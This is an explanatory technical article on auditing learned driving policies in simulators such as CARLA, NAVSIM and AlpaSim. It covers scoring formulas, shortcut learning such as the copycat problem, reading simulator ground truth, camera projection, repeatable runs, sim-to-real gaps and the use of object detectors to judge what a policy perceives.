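# Auditing Learned Driving Policies in Simulation with Ground Truth, Object Detectors and Visualisation

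## What is a learned driving policy, and why is its score not enough?

A learned driving policy is a neural network that takes in a vehicle's sensor data, or a description of the surrounding traffic, and returns a driving action or a path to follow. Engineers don't write its rules but fit millions of parameters to examples of driving, or to a reward, so nobody can read the policy the way they would read a program. Researchers therefore mostly judge it by letting it drive, in a simulator or on recorded traffic, and computing a score. An auditor also wants to know why the policy drives as it does, and the score is a poor guide to that.

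### Inputs, outputs and training

Driving policies differ in the inputs they use. The policy in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), an open release from a driving research group, uses only the front camera, taking the current frame and one from a second earlier. It also receives the speed of the ego vehicle (the vehicle it drives) and, optionally, target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the route. TransFuser, an older design, adds lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that combines this cloud with three camera images stitched into one wide strip. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) tests planners that receive no camera images and instead work from a list of road users with their positions,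 plus rows of points that trace the lanes.

Policies also differ in what they output. One planner that Zhou and colleagues test outputs controls directly, as an acceleration and a turning rate. TransFuser outputs a single path, a series of positions for the next few seconds. Another planner in Zhou and colleagues' comparison proposes six paths and gives each a probability. Some recent policies score a large set of candidate paths and drive the highest-scoring one. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) builds its method on that scoring step, and *Driving on Registers* (2026) ranks its candidates with the same weights that the benchmark later applies to the chosen path. With such a policy, an auditor can also inspect the rejected paths and their scores.

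Some self-driving systems are modular, with separate parts for perception, localisation, planning and control. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020), Stanley, the car that won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, ran about thirty modules in six layers. When a modular car misbehaves, an engineer can trace the fault to, say, a missed detection. But information is lost each time one module passes its output to the next. If perception passes on only boxes around objects, the planner cannot use the glow of headlights from a car still hidden from view. An end-to-end policy, trained as one network from raw sensor data to action or path, can use that glow. However, it has few intermediate outputs to check, and Tampuu and colleagues consider this its main weakness for anyone trying to explain an error.

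Most of these policies learn by imitation. An expert drives, a recorder stores the observations o, the navigation commands c ("take the next right") and the expert's actions a, and an optimiser searches for the parameters θ that bring the policy π closest to the expert:

θ* = arg min over θ of Σᵢ ℓ( π(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

Here ℓ measures the gap between the two actions, and the formula has no term for the expert's reasons for acting. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) sets the problem up this way in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The expert was a program with privileged information, meaning access to the true state of the scene, which the trained policy would not have.

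Reinforcement learning trains a policy with a reward instead of an expert. Zhou and colleagues give 10 points for reaching the goal and subtract points when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. Their planner trained only on this reward reached its goal in 4.4% of ordinary test scenes, compared with 51.0% for imitation, though ten passes through the data may have been too few.

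Imitation learning has a known weakness called distribution shift. The recordings cover only the situations the expert got into, but the policy's own small errors lead it into others. If the expert always kept to the middle of the lane, the network has no example of how to get back there after drifting away.

### Three ways to test a policy

Such errors never build up in open-loop evaluation. The tester feeds recorded sensor data to the policy and compares the planned path with the one the human driver took, usually by average displacement error, the mean distance between the two. This takes few resources but can mislead badly. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example with a recorded drive at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane at 70 km/h has an error of 18.75 metres, while one that keeps the speed but swerves 1.8 metres, off the road, has an error of 0.90 metres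 and so scores about twenty times better.

In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives in a simulator, and each action changes its next sensor input. Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on CARLA, tests policies this way on 220 routes covering 44 types of interactive scenario. Closed-loop evaluation exposes errors that accumulate, but it must run step by step and needs a simulator that can generate convincing sensor data on demand.

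NAVSIM sits between the two. The policy receives one recorded moment and outputs a four-second path. A controller and a simple model of vehicle motion then move the ego vehicle along that path at ten steps a second, with no replanning, while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The benchmark can therefore check for collisions and lane departures without rendering new images. It cannot check whether the policy would have corrected its path two seconds in, because the policy receives no new input after the first moment.

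The second version of NAVSIM, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), tries to fix this. It renders extra camera views in advance, from positions beside, ahead of and behind the place where the human driver ended up. The policy plans again from each view, and the views nearest the end of its first plan count most. Other vehicles now react to the ego vehicle by a fixed rule. Across 83 planners, the score correlated with closed-loop scores at r = 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage, while displacement error showed almost no correlation. But all 83 planners received ground truth (the true state of the scene) instead of camera images, so the result is only indirect evidence about camera policies.

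### The scores as formulas

CARLA's public leaderboard multiplies two numbers for each route. R is the percentage of the route that the policy completed, and P is a penalty for infractions:

driving score = R × P, with P = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ cⱼ nⱼ)

where nⱼ counts the infractions of type j and cⱼ is their coefficient. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets the coefficients at 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for another vehicle and 0.60 for a static object. Running a red light costs 0.40, as does failing to yield to an emergency vehicle or letting a blocked scenario time out, and running a stop sign costs 0.25. Driving too slowly for the traffic costs up to 0.40. Distance driven off the road earns nothing.

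If a policy completes 90% of a route, runs one red light and hits one car, then P = 1 / (1 + 0.40 + 0.70) = 0.476, and its driving score is 90 × 0.476 = 42.9. A very different policy, one that drove faultlessly for 43% of the route and then stopped for good, would get practically the same score, speed penalties aside.

Older results need to be read with care, because CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplied together a factor for each infraction instead. Under that rule, the same drive would score 90 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 37.8. Some entrants found they could score higher by stopping early than by driving on and risking another penalty, so CARLA changed the rule. The current page is still inconsistent, as its sample result shows a penalty factor of 0.8 for one red light, but the stated formula gives 0.71.

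NAVSIM's PDM score takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that used the same scoring to choose among its own paths. With the coefficients in *NAVSIM* (2024) it reads:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

The extended version, which Cao and colleagues define, is:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

| Term | What it checks | Values |
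|---|---|---|
| NC | no collision for which the ego vehicle is at fault | 0, ½ (static object), 1 |
| DAC | all four corners of the vehicle stay on drivable ground | 0, 1 |
| DDC | no substantial driving against oncoming traffic | 0, ½, 1 |
| TLC | obedience to traffic lights | 0, 1 |
| EP | progress, as a share of what a safe reference planner could achieve | 0 to 1 |
| TTC | more than 0.9 seconds to any collision if the vehicle held its speed and heading | 0, 1 |
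| C, HC | acceleration and jerk within limits; HC also counts the motion just before the plan | 0, 1 |
| LK | no prolonged drift from the lane's centre | 0, 1 |
| EC | successive plans agree in their dynamics | 0, 1 |

The terms in front of the bracket multiply the rest of the score, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. A plan with EP = 0.8 and full marks elsewhere gets a PDM score of (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.92, but the same plan with one corner of the car over the kerb gets zero. EPDMS also has a human filter, which ignores a policy's violation if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. This excuses labelling errors and brief detours into the opposite lane around a parked van. Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics*, an adaptation for an open-source driving system, exempts EC from the filter because EC compares the policy's plans with each other.

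Second-hand versions of these formulas are not always reliable. *WAM Flow* (2026) gives an EPDMS formula with weights of 5 for LK and EC and a divisor of 22, which conflicts with the definition above. *S2Planner* (2026) also warns that readers cannot recompute a benchmark score from a table of averages. If a policy gets full marks in one scene and fails both NC and DAC in another, its mean score is 0.5, but the product of the averaged columns is at most 0.25.

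### Good scores for bad reasons

A policy that ignores every sensor and holds its current speed and heading scored 79% on the unfiltered driving data behind NAVSIM, where the human drivers scored 91%. It scored this high because keeping the same speed and heading is usually right. NAVSIM therefore removed scenes that this baseline could handle, along with scenes where even the human record scored badly, and the gap widened to 22% against 95%. The filter catches policies that never use their sensors, but a network that uses them some of the time and extrapolates its own motion the rest of the time can still score well.

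Researchers call this habit the copycat problem, in which an imitator predicts the expert's next action from its own past motion instead of from the road. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is the classic account of the underlying fault. It describes an imagined network that learns to drive from images that include a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the recordings almost perfectly with the rule "brake when the light is on", but the rule is useless on the road because the light comes on only after someone has braked. If the dashboard is masked, the network has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

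The driving figures they cite, from earlier experiments by other researchers in the video game GTA V, are stronger evidence than the thought experiment. Two policies had the same architecture, but only one received the car's past positions. That policy predicted the held-out expert data better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but drove worse, covering about half the distance with 2.94 interventions against 1.30 and 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The spread on the collision counts is wide, but all the driving measures rank the two policies in the opposite order to the validation score.

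Codevilla and colleagues found a related fault in CARLA the same year and called it the inertia problem. A car waiting at a red light nearly always stays still in the next instant, so the network associates low speed with not accelerating and then has trouble setting off again. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) popularised the name "copycat". Its remedy worked well when the network received a compact description of the state, but did not yet make a significant difference with images.

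The problem has not gone away. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes it in terms of a hidden common cause. A hazard on the road makes the expert brake and also switches on the brake light, and the imitator links the two effects. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues tested for the problem by keeping the first second of motion from real scenes and assigning new destinations, so that a car that went straight on in the recording might now have to turn left. Their imitation planner reached 51.0% of the original goals but 30.8% of the new ones, even when the simulator always picked whichever of the planner's six paths ended nearest the goal.

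Some of that drop occurred because the planner's network did not receive the goal as an input. A second planner, which combined imitation with reinforcement learning and did receive the goal, reached 49.6%. It also collided more often and left the road in 26.8% of scenes, compared with 8.9% for the first planner. Much of the gain came from cars that got stuck under the first planner but either arrived or crashed under the second.

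KE:SAI, the most recent account, still treats the ego speed as one of two cues that invite shortcuts. A policy that relies on it keeps its speed and brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The other cue is the target points, towards which a policy may steer even when one lies off the road. KE:SAI withholds both cues at first. The network learns perception without them, then planning with the speed, and only then receives target points. The recipe also adds a past camera frame, on the grounds that a single image contains no motion and leaves the ego speed as the only clue to it. Whether information about the past is harmful therefore depends on how the network uses it, which no driving score measures.

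Suppose a policy brakes behind a slowing car and gets full marks for the scene. It may have responded to the car, to its own falling speed, or to a shadow that happened to accompany braking in the training data. To tell these apart, an auditor has to answer four questions. The first is what was in the scene, which can be read from the simulator's records. The second is which parts of the input carried weight in the policy's computation. The third is what the network's internal activity encoded, for example whether it encoded the other car's distance. The fourth is what changed the policy's action. To answer that one, the auditor has to intervene by deleting the car, running the same moment again, and checking whether the policy still brakes.

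## What ground truth does a simulator supply, and do its findings hold on the road?

To draw a street, a simulator has to store the position, shape and type of everything on it. An auditor can read those records to see what was in front of the car when the policy braked, so nobody has to label the image afterwards. According to CARLA, its current release, version 1.0, supplies object masks, depth and bounding boxes for every frame. The auditor has to match these to what the policy's sensors picked up before using them. It is harder to tell whether the findings hold outside the simulator, because the policy may respond differently to a drawn street than to a real one.

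### What an auditor can read from CARLA

CARLA uses the word "actor" for vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signals. Each actor has a pose (its location and rotation) and a three-dimensional bounding box. CARLA's tutorial *Bounding boxes* shows how to read the corners of that box in world coordinates. The boxes of buildings, road signs and traffic lights come from a separate query on the map, so an auditor who asks only for vehicles and pedestrians will have no box for a red light that stopped the car.

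Other records come as images. The auditor attaches extra cameras at the same position and angle as the policy's own camera, and their pixels hold facts about the scene instead of colours. CARLA's *Sensors reference* describes a semantic segmentation camera, which stores the class of the visible object in each pixel's red value. The instance segmentation camera adds an identity number in green and blue. In the documentation's example, a pixel with the values 10, 20 and 55 belongs to vehicle 20-55, so two overlapping cars stay distinct. (Auditors should take the class numbers from the documentation of the version they run.)

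A depth camera spreads each distance over the three colour values:

distance in metres = 1000 × (R + 256 G + 65,536 B) / 16,777,215

A surface 20 metres away gives R = 184, G = 30 and B = 5. The simulator also has a semantic lidar, which returns the class and index of the object each laser ray hit.

An auditor needs to know a traffic light's colour and which lane it governs. The release notes *CARLA 0.9.12 Release* (corkyw10, 2021) list functions that return the stretch of road a light affects and the lights at a given junction. These functions let an auditor distinguish a policy that ran its own red light from one that rightly ignored the light for the turning lane. A collision detector records the frame number, the other object and the impulse whenever its vehicle hits something.

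All these records describe the simulator's data, which can differ from the image it draws. For example, the lane invasion detector uses a file that describes the road layout. If that file differs from the drawn map, the detector can report that the car crossed a lane that isn't visible, according to CARLA's documentation.

### From metres to pixels

To compare an object's position with an image or a heatmap, the auditor must find which pixels the object falls on. CARLA gives positions in world coordinates, so the script first subtracts the camera's position and undoes its rotation. The result is the object's position relative to the camera: X metres ahead, Y to the right and Z above.

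A simple camera model sends every ray of light through one point. If the image plane sits f pixels from that point, similar triangles make the sideways offset in the image f × Y/X. The image is w pixels wide and h pixels high, with rows counted from the top, so the column u and row v are:

u = w/2 + f × Y/X

v = h/2 − f × Z/X

The field of view fixes f, the focal length. A point at the right edge of the image has an offset of w/2 and lies at half the field of view, where Y/X = tan(fov/2). Therefore:

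f = w / (2 × tan(fov/2))

CARLA's default camera has 800 by 600 pixels and a field of view of 90 degrees. The tangent of half that angle is 1, so the focal length is 800/2 = 400 pixels. A pedestrian 1.8 metres tall, 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right is centred on column 400 + 400 × 2/20 = 440 and is 400 × 1.8/20 = 36 pixels high. If the camera is level and 2 metres above a flat road, the pedestrian's feet are 2 metres below it and the top of the head is 0.2 metres below it, which puts them in rows 340 and 304. At 40 metres, the same person would be 18 pixels high.

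Because the formula divides by X, it can also give image positions for objects behind the camera. A pedestrian 20 metres behind and 2 metres to the left has Y/X = −2/−20, so the formula again gives column 440, but with the feet above the head. CARLA's tutorial avoids these false projections by first checking that the object is in front of the vehicle.

To draw a two-dimensional box around an object, the tutorial projects the corners of its three-dimensional box onto the image and keeps the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest values. Its export script saves only boxes that lie wholly inside the image and belong to vehicles within 50 metres. That may be fine for training data, but it's a poor choice for an audit. The script would often drop a car at the critical moment when it cuts in from the next lane, because the car often straddles the edge of the image.

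### Removing what the policy could not see

A projected box shows where an object would appear if nothing stood in front of it. According to CARLA, the tutorial doesn't account for overlapping boxes. A pedestrian hidden behind a van therefore gets a box drawn over the van, and a careless auditor would blame the policy for not responding to someone it couldn't detect.

An auditor can usually use instance masks to work out how much of a pedestrian the camera could see. The auditor counts the pixels that carry the pedestrian's identity number, and a count of zero means the camera had no view of the person. If a van hides part of the pedestrian, the auditor can render the same frame without the van and count again. If the pedestrian has 60 visible pixels with the van and 240 without it, a quarter of the person was in view.

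The depth image can also show whether an object is hidden. If a pedestrian stands 20 metres ahead but the depth camera reads 12 metres at those pixels, something is in the way. The comparison needs a margin because an object's visible surface is nearer than its centre. Seen from behind, the rear of a 4.5-metre car is 2.25 metres closer than its midpoint. But a margin that wide would also count a pedestrian standing a metre behind a fence as visible. *Automatic Vehicle 2D Bounding Box Annotation Module for CARLA Simulator*, an add-on that drops the boxes of hidden vehicles, lets users set the depth margin, and its author admits that the filter isn't fully accurate.

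In the depth method, the script must also compare the depth image with X, not with the straight-line distance, because CARLA describes the image as a z-buffer, which records distance along the camera's axis. An object 20 metres ahead and 20 metres to the right is 28.3 metres away in a straight line, but the depth camera reads 20. A script that compared this reading with 28.3 would wrongly mark the object as hidden.

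The filter also has to match the policy's real inputs. If the policy shrinks its image to half width, the pedestrian of 36 pixels covers only 18. If the policy also takes a frame from a second earlier, as KE:SAI's does, that frame may clearly show a child who is now behind a van. A hidden car can also cast light or a shadow onto the road. Zero visible pixels therefore rules out a direct view of the object in that frame, but not other clues to its presence.

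Lidar ground truth can include points that the policy never received. CARLA's ordinary lidar discards 45% of its points at random by default, to imitate a real sensor, while the semantic lidar that supplies the ground truth discards none. A distant pedestrian with three points in the ground truth would lose all three about 9% of the time (0.45³), before any loss from weak reflections. Auditors can find out what the policy received by counting the points in its own cloud.

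### Running the same moment again

We can learn little about a car's effect by deleting it and rerunning the scene unless the scene would otherwise have played out the same way. CARLA doesn't guarantee this by default, because its server runs as fast as it can without waiting for the policy, and the length of each time-step varies with the computer's processing time.

CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* gives the conditions for a repeatable run:

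- In synchronous mode, the server waits for a signal from the auditor's program before each step. The auditor has to switch this on before loading or reloading the map, because otherwise small timing differences can affect the physics and the traffic lights.
- The time-step stays fixed. At 0.05 seconds, the simulator takes 20 steps for each simulated second.
- The world gets a fresh load for every repetition.
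- The program sends its commands in batches, since a busy server can occasionally lose single ones.
- The Traffic Manager, which drives the other vehicles, also runs in synchronous mode and starts from a fixed random seed.

CARLA introduced that seed in *What better way to round off the year than with the release* (2020), which states that asynchronous mode cannot be deterministic.

Synchrony also matters for matching records to images, because camera images usually arrive a couple of frames late. At 20 steps a second, a two-frame delay is a tenth of a second, and a car crossing at 10 metres a second moves one metre in that time. If the car is 20 metres away, its box lands 20 pixels from its image. Every sensor record has a frame number, and the auditor should pair records by that number rather than by order of arrival.

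These conditions make the physics, collisions and traffic repeatable, but not the policy itself. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order on two runs, which can slightly change the steering, and in closed-loop driving that difference can grow. It's therefore worth running the unchanged scene several times first. If the car's stopping point varies by half a metre across those runs, a shift of 30 centimetres after deleting a parked van isn't evidence that the policy responded to the van.

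CARLA's *Recorder* explains that the simulator logs the actors' movements and traffic light changes during a drive, then reproduces them in playback. The ego vehicle also repeats its recorded path, so playback doesn't test the policy's choices. But an auditor can attach an instance camera to a drive that was recorded without one, or list every collision and start playback three seconds before the one of interest.

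The default file holds only the data needed for playback, so users who want velocities and bounding boxes must request them when they start recording. An hour-long recording with 100 vehicles and 50 traffic lights takes about 200 megabytes. When playback reaches the end of the recording, vehicles switch to autopilot and pedestrians stop, so what follows is not part of the original scene.

### What is exact in other simulators

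The CARLA simulator runs on a game engine, as does AirSim, which Microsoft stopped developing in December 2023. Artists and programmers made everything in these simulated worlds, so the records of each object's shape, class and position are exact. But the look of the streets and the behaviour of the traffic only imitate those of real roads.

Waymax, V-Max and GPUDrive instead replay logs of real traffic. They represent road users as boxes that move over a map, and they render no camera images. This suits planners that take a list of objects as input, like the ones Zhou and colleagues tested. Because the boxes are the planner's input, the auditor knows exactly what it received and doesn't have to consider whether rendered images are realistic. But the boxes are themselves estimates that a perception system or a human labeller derived from recorded sensor data, and any cyclist they missed is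 also missing from the simulation.

Other simulators use neural networks to produce the sensor images. HUGSIM and NVIDIA's AlpaSim start from recorded drives and use Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. An optimiser adjusts the blobs until pictures drawn from them match the recorded frames. The simulator can then draw the street from positions the recording car never reached.

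NVIDIA's AlpaSim runs the policy, renderer, traffic, vehicle controller and physics as separate programs, coordinated by a central one, so an auditor can replace the renderer or add an artificial delay without changing the policy. The simulation runs in a closed loop, with new camera images rendered at every step. The first release included about 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each, or five hours of driving.

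In September 2026, KE:SAI, NVIDIA and the research group OpenDriveLab announced a public competition on AlpaSim. Policies must fit in 16 gibibytes of graphics memory and aim for ten plans a second. They drive from camera images, and the simulator uses its maps only to compute the metrics. The test covers thousands of scenes from ten countries, but the scenes stay private and the organisers run the submissions. To inspect a run, an outside auditor has to use the smaller validation sets.

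The Waymo World Model departs further from the recording. Waymo adopted it in February 2026 to create situations that its cars rarely meet, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. It builds on Genie 3, a Google network that generates interactive scenes, and it also produces lidar data. Users control the scene through driving actions, a layout of the objects, or text. The layout shows the auditor what the user requested, but the generated images may not match it. If the user asks for a pedestrian at 20 metres and the network draws one at 23, the layout gives the wrong distance for the scene that the policy saw.

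| Kind of simulator | Examples | Exact | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-engine world | CARLA, AirSim | shape, class, position and visibility of each object | appearance, traffic behaviour, vehicle physics |
| Replayed object log | Waymax, V-Max, GPUDrive | the object list that the planner receives | the original boxes, and how others would react to the ego vehicle |
| Reconstructed scene | AlpaSim, HUGSIM | the ego vehicle's simulated position, and the original recorded frames | object boxes, depth, and every view away from the recorded path |
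| Generated scene | Waymo World Model | the instructions given to the network | everything in the picture |

The categories have started to merge. In September 2025, MattRoweEAIF announced in *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (2025) that CARLA would work with NuRec, the reconstruction software behind AlpaSim's images. The same release added Cosmos Transfer1, a network that uses a text prompt to redraw CARLA's output with different buildings, vehicles, weather or light. CARLA's masks still describe the original scene. If the network shifts a kerb or paints over a distant cyclist, the mask no longer matches the picture, so an auditor should check a sample of redrawn frames before relying on the labels.

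### Do rendered images mislead?

If a heatmap shows a policy ignoring pedestrians in CARLA, the policy may have a real blind spot, or it may have learned from photographs and rely on some texture that the rendered pedestrians lack. The opposite error is also possible, since a policy may stop for every simulated pedestrian only because they all stand out sharply from the background. This problem matters less when the policy learned in CARLA and the auditor makes claims only about its driving there, but it matters a great deal once anyone extends those claims to a car on the road.

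CARLA's documentation shows some differences between its simulated sensors and real ones. Its camera imitates grain, lens flare, darkened corners and the glow around bright lights, using approximations with settings that somebody chose. Its lidar measures angles perfectly, and distances too unless the user adds noise. All points from one lidar measurement also show the scene at a single instant. A real spinning lidar that turns ten times a second takes a tenth of a second for one sweep, during which a car at 20 metres a second travels 2 metres. Real systems have to correct for that movement, and they do so imperfectly. For cameras, CARLA's newest version traces light through models of real lenses and calibrates against real driving datasets.

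Reconstructed scenes start from real photographs and so avoid much of this, but they get worse as the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path. If the optimiser placed a pedestrian at 22 metres when the true distance was 20, the image can still look right from the recorded position, because the optimiser adjusted it to match that view. But when the policy steers 2 metres to the side, the projection formula gives a shift of 400 × 2/22 = 36.4 pixels instead of the correct 400 × 2/20 = 40, an error of nearly 4 pixels. Surfaces that no camera recorded, like the road behind a parked lorry, are worse still, since there is no photograph to match. The images are therefore least reliable when a policy swerves to avoid a hazard, which is when an auditor most wants to trust them.

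Traffic can also be unrealistic. Suppose two cars in a replayed log are driving at 10 metres a second, 15 metres apart. The policy controls the one in front and brakes at 3 metres per second squared for a pedestrian whom the original driver had passed. The car behind repeats its recording without slowing down. It closes the gap after √(2 × 15/3) = 3.2 seconds, just before the front car comes to rest, and the simulator records a crash that a real driver would probably have prevented. A recorded car can also slow down unnecessarily, for a human driver who is no longer there. CARLA's traffic does react, but it follows programmed rules. On its largest maps, according to corkyw10, vehicles far from the ego vehicle go dormant and can reappear near it, so their logged paths may contain jumps that no real car could make.

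### What paired runs can show

The most convincing reply to the objection that simulator findings may not hold on the road is to run the same scene in both settings and compare the results. NVIDIA reports such a comparison for AlpaSim, called Sim2Val. Adding simulated drives to the evaluation reduced the variance of important real-world metrics by up to 83%.

That figure is easier to judge with some statistics. A standard way to combine paired runs is called a control variate. Let r be the average result of n real drives, s the average of their simulated twins, and m the average over a very large number of simulated drives. The adjusted estimate of real performance is:

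r − β × (s − m)

If the n scenes happen to be easy, their simulated twins will score above m, and the formula lowers the real average to correct for this. With the best choice of β, the variance falls from σ²/n to (1 − ρ²) × σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single real result and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results for the same scene. If Sim2Val works this way, a reduction of 83% means 1 − ρ² = 0.17, so ρ is about 0.91. Using the simulator, n real drives would then give the same variance as nearly 6n real drives without it.

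A correlation that high would be good news, but "up to" 83% is the best case, and the figure comes from the company that makes the simulator. Correlation also doesn't detect a constant error. If every simulated car stopped exactly 2 metres shorter than its real twin, ρ would be 1 even though every simulated stopping distance was wrong. The correlation that Cao and colleagues found between NAVSIM's newer score and closed-loop scores doesn't show whether findings hold on the road, because both scores come from simulation.

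More importantly for an audit, none of these figures measures what the policy attended to. A policy could brake at the same place in simulation and on the road, but because of the pedestrian in one and the crossing's painted stripes in the other. Testing for this requires pairs of real and rendered images, and reconstructed scenes suit it well because the original photograph exists for every point on the recorded path. The auditor renders the view from the same position, gives the policy each image in turn, and compares the planned paths and heatmaps. Some disagreement is normal, so the auditor also needs a baseline, such as how much the path and heatmap change when the photograph is slightly brightened.

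An object detector, a network that marks objects with boxes and class names, can quickly check the renderer. If, for example, a detector trained on photographs finds 90 of 100 pedestrians in the real frames but only 70 in the rendered copies, the rendering has lost something the detector uses, and the policy may use it too. Equal performance on both is mildly reassuring, though the policy may depend on cues that the detector doesn't use.

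In CARLA, where no original photograph exists, the auditor can redraw one scene in several styles and see whether the policy's action changes. If the policy brakes for the pedestrian at noon, in rain and among different buildings, the finding depends less on how one renderer draws the scene. But all the styles come from the same network and may share its faults.

None of these comparisons fully covers the deletion test, the experiment auditors most want to run. A real recording of a street with a pedestrian has no matching recording without one, so it can confirm only half of the test. Checking the other half requires staging the scene on a closed track, driving it with and without a dummy pedestrian, and seeing whether the policy's response changes as much as it did in the simulator. KE:SAI now has a research vehicle for real-world tests, which it expects to help with sensor noise and calibration.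 Until a given policy has been tested on the road or track in this way, a fault found in simulation is best treated as a strong reason to look for the same fault in real recordings.

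## What can an object detector reveal about what a policy perceives?

Whether an object detector's boxes show what the driving policy perceives depends on how the detector relates to the policy. The detector can be a separate network that receives the same images, an extra output on the policy's own network, or the part of the policy that gives the planner its list of objects.

### Where the detector sits

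A separate detector shows what a network could have found in the image. Suppose a policy doesn't react to a cyclist, but an unrelated detector boxes that cyclist in the same frame at the same resolution. The image then contained enough information to detect the cyclist, despite any darkness or distance. But the box isn't evidence that the policy detected the cyclist, because the two networks share only their input.

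A detection head is a small output network that locates objects, taking as input the policy's internal features, which are the numbers its layers compute from the image. A segmentation head uses the same input to assign a class to every pixel. If the detection head locates a cyclist correctly, information about the cyclist got at least as far as those features. A miss is less conclusive, because the head may be too small or may have been trained on too few cyclists.

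In a modular system, the detector is part of the policy and feeds the planner, so if the detector misses a cyclist, so does the policy. This is the only arrangement in which the detector's boxes fully describe the objects the planner could take into account.

UniAD, a widely used research policy, falls in between. As Look (2026) explains in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, its tracking, mapping and forecasting modules pass features to a learned planner, and a final step pushes the path away from space that the network predicts other vehicles will occupy. UniAD's boxes are therefore close to what its planner uses, but they are not the planner's input. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows two UniAD failures that would be hard to distinguish using only a crash report. In one, UniAD fails to detect a bus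 in front of the ego vehicle. In the other, it detects a road user coming from the side but still plans to go straight.

### Matching boxes to ground truth

To count a detector's hits and misses, an auditor has to decide when a box matches a real object. The usual measure is intersection over union:

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one of them covers

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and many tests accept a match from 0.5. A pedestrian 20 metres from CARLA's default camera is 12 pixels wide and 36 high. If the detector's box is the right size but 4 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 8 × 36 = 288 pixels, the combined area is 576 and the IoU is exactly 0.5. The same error on a car 36 pixels wide gives 0.8. With an error of 5 pixels, the pedestrian would count as missed and the detector's box as a false alarm, though the extra pixel would hardly matter for planning.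 For questions about braking, it often makes more sense to match detections to objects by the distance between their positions on the ground.

The matching script usually starts with the most confident box and lets each real object match only one box. Two ratios then summarise the result:

precision = matched boxes / all boxes

recall = matched objects / all real objects

If 50 pedestrians are visible and the detector draws 45 boxes, 40 of which match pedestrians, its precision is 40/45 = 89% and its recall is 40/50 = 80%. Accepting less confident boxes usually raises recall and lowers precision, so both numbers are needed to judge the detector.

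Both ratios count a cyclist 80 metres away in a side street the same as one just ahead of the bumper. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) instead scores detections by their influence on a planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) splits each perception error into a part that changes the planner's preference between two actions and a part that does not. Placing a cyclist's box half a metre too far to the side may be harmless on an otherwise empty road, but serious if it moves the cyclist out of the ego vehicle's lane.

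*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) applies this idea by giving the planner hypothetical objects and noting where one would change its action. The method then directs perception to those places. Depending on the dataset, it found between 41% and 75% of the objects that an initial detection pass had missed and that would each require braking on their own.

Detector errors are easy to measure in a simulator, where ground truth is available. In real recordings without labels, the auditor may have to use a detector in place of ground truth, and its errors then carry over into the findings. Suppose a recording contains 100 pedestrians for whom the car should brake, and the policy fails to respond to 10 of them. The detector finds 80. If its misses were unrelated to the policy's, the auditor would expect to find 8 failures among those 80, which is still the correct rate of 10%.

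The detector and the policy are likely to perform poorly on the same dark, distant figures. If the detector misses 8 of the 10 pedestrians whom the policy ignored, the auditor finds 2 failures in 80, or 2.5%. If the detector also makes five false detections, which the policy rightly ignores, the count becomes 7 in 85, or 8.2%. That is close to the true rate only by luck, and five of the seven listed failures never happened. Auditors can guard against these errors by having people label a random sample of frames, including frames where the detector found nothing.

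### Policies that report their own perception

Many driving policies have auxiliary heads trained together with the driving output. Ishihara, Kanervisto and colleagues, in *Multi-task Learning with Attention for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, added three such heads to a camera policy in CARLA. The heads predict a class for each pixel, a depth map, and the state of the traffic light facing the car. They were added partly to improve the driving and partly to let an operator debug the policy by looking at these predictions.

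Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable End-to-End Driving Model for Implicit Scene Understanding*, attached four heads to a shared block of features, for objects, the road layout, traffic rules and the weather. They describe the heads' output as only a partial observation of those features. Their training loss shows why a head can report an object that the planner ignores:

L = λ₁ L_path + λ₂ L_objects + λ₃ L_map + λ₄ L_rules + λ₅ L_weather

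Each term in the loss compares one output with its own correct answer, and the λs set the terms' relative weights. Because no term compares the outputs with each other, the loss does not directly penalise a path that runs through a box the same network has predicted.

The detector's value as evidence also depends on how each head processes the shared features. These features form a grid of 8 by 8 cells with 1,024 numbers in each. The object head enlarges this grid into a map, which preserves positions. The planning head first averages all 64 cells into one, then reduces the 1,024 numbers to 128. A strong response to a cyclist in a single cell contributes only a sixty-fourth of its value to that average. The network can learn to compensate by encoding positions in the numbers, but a correct box on the object map doesn't prove that it did. In Ishihara and colleagues' policy, too, the traffic-light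 head and the driving output receive features through separate filters, so a prediction of "red" doesn't guarantee that the driving output received that information.

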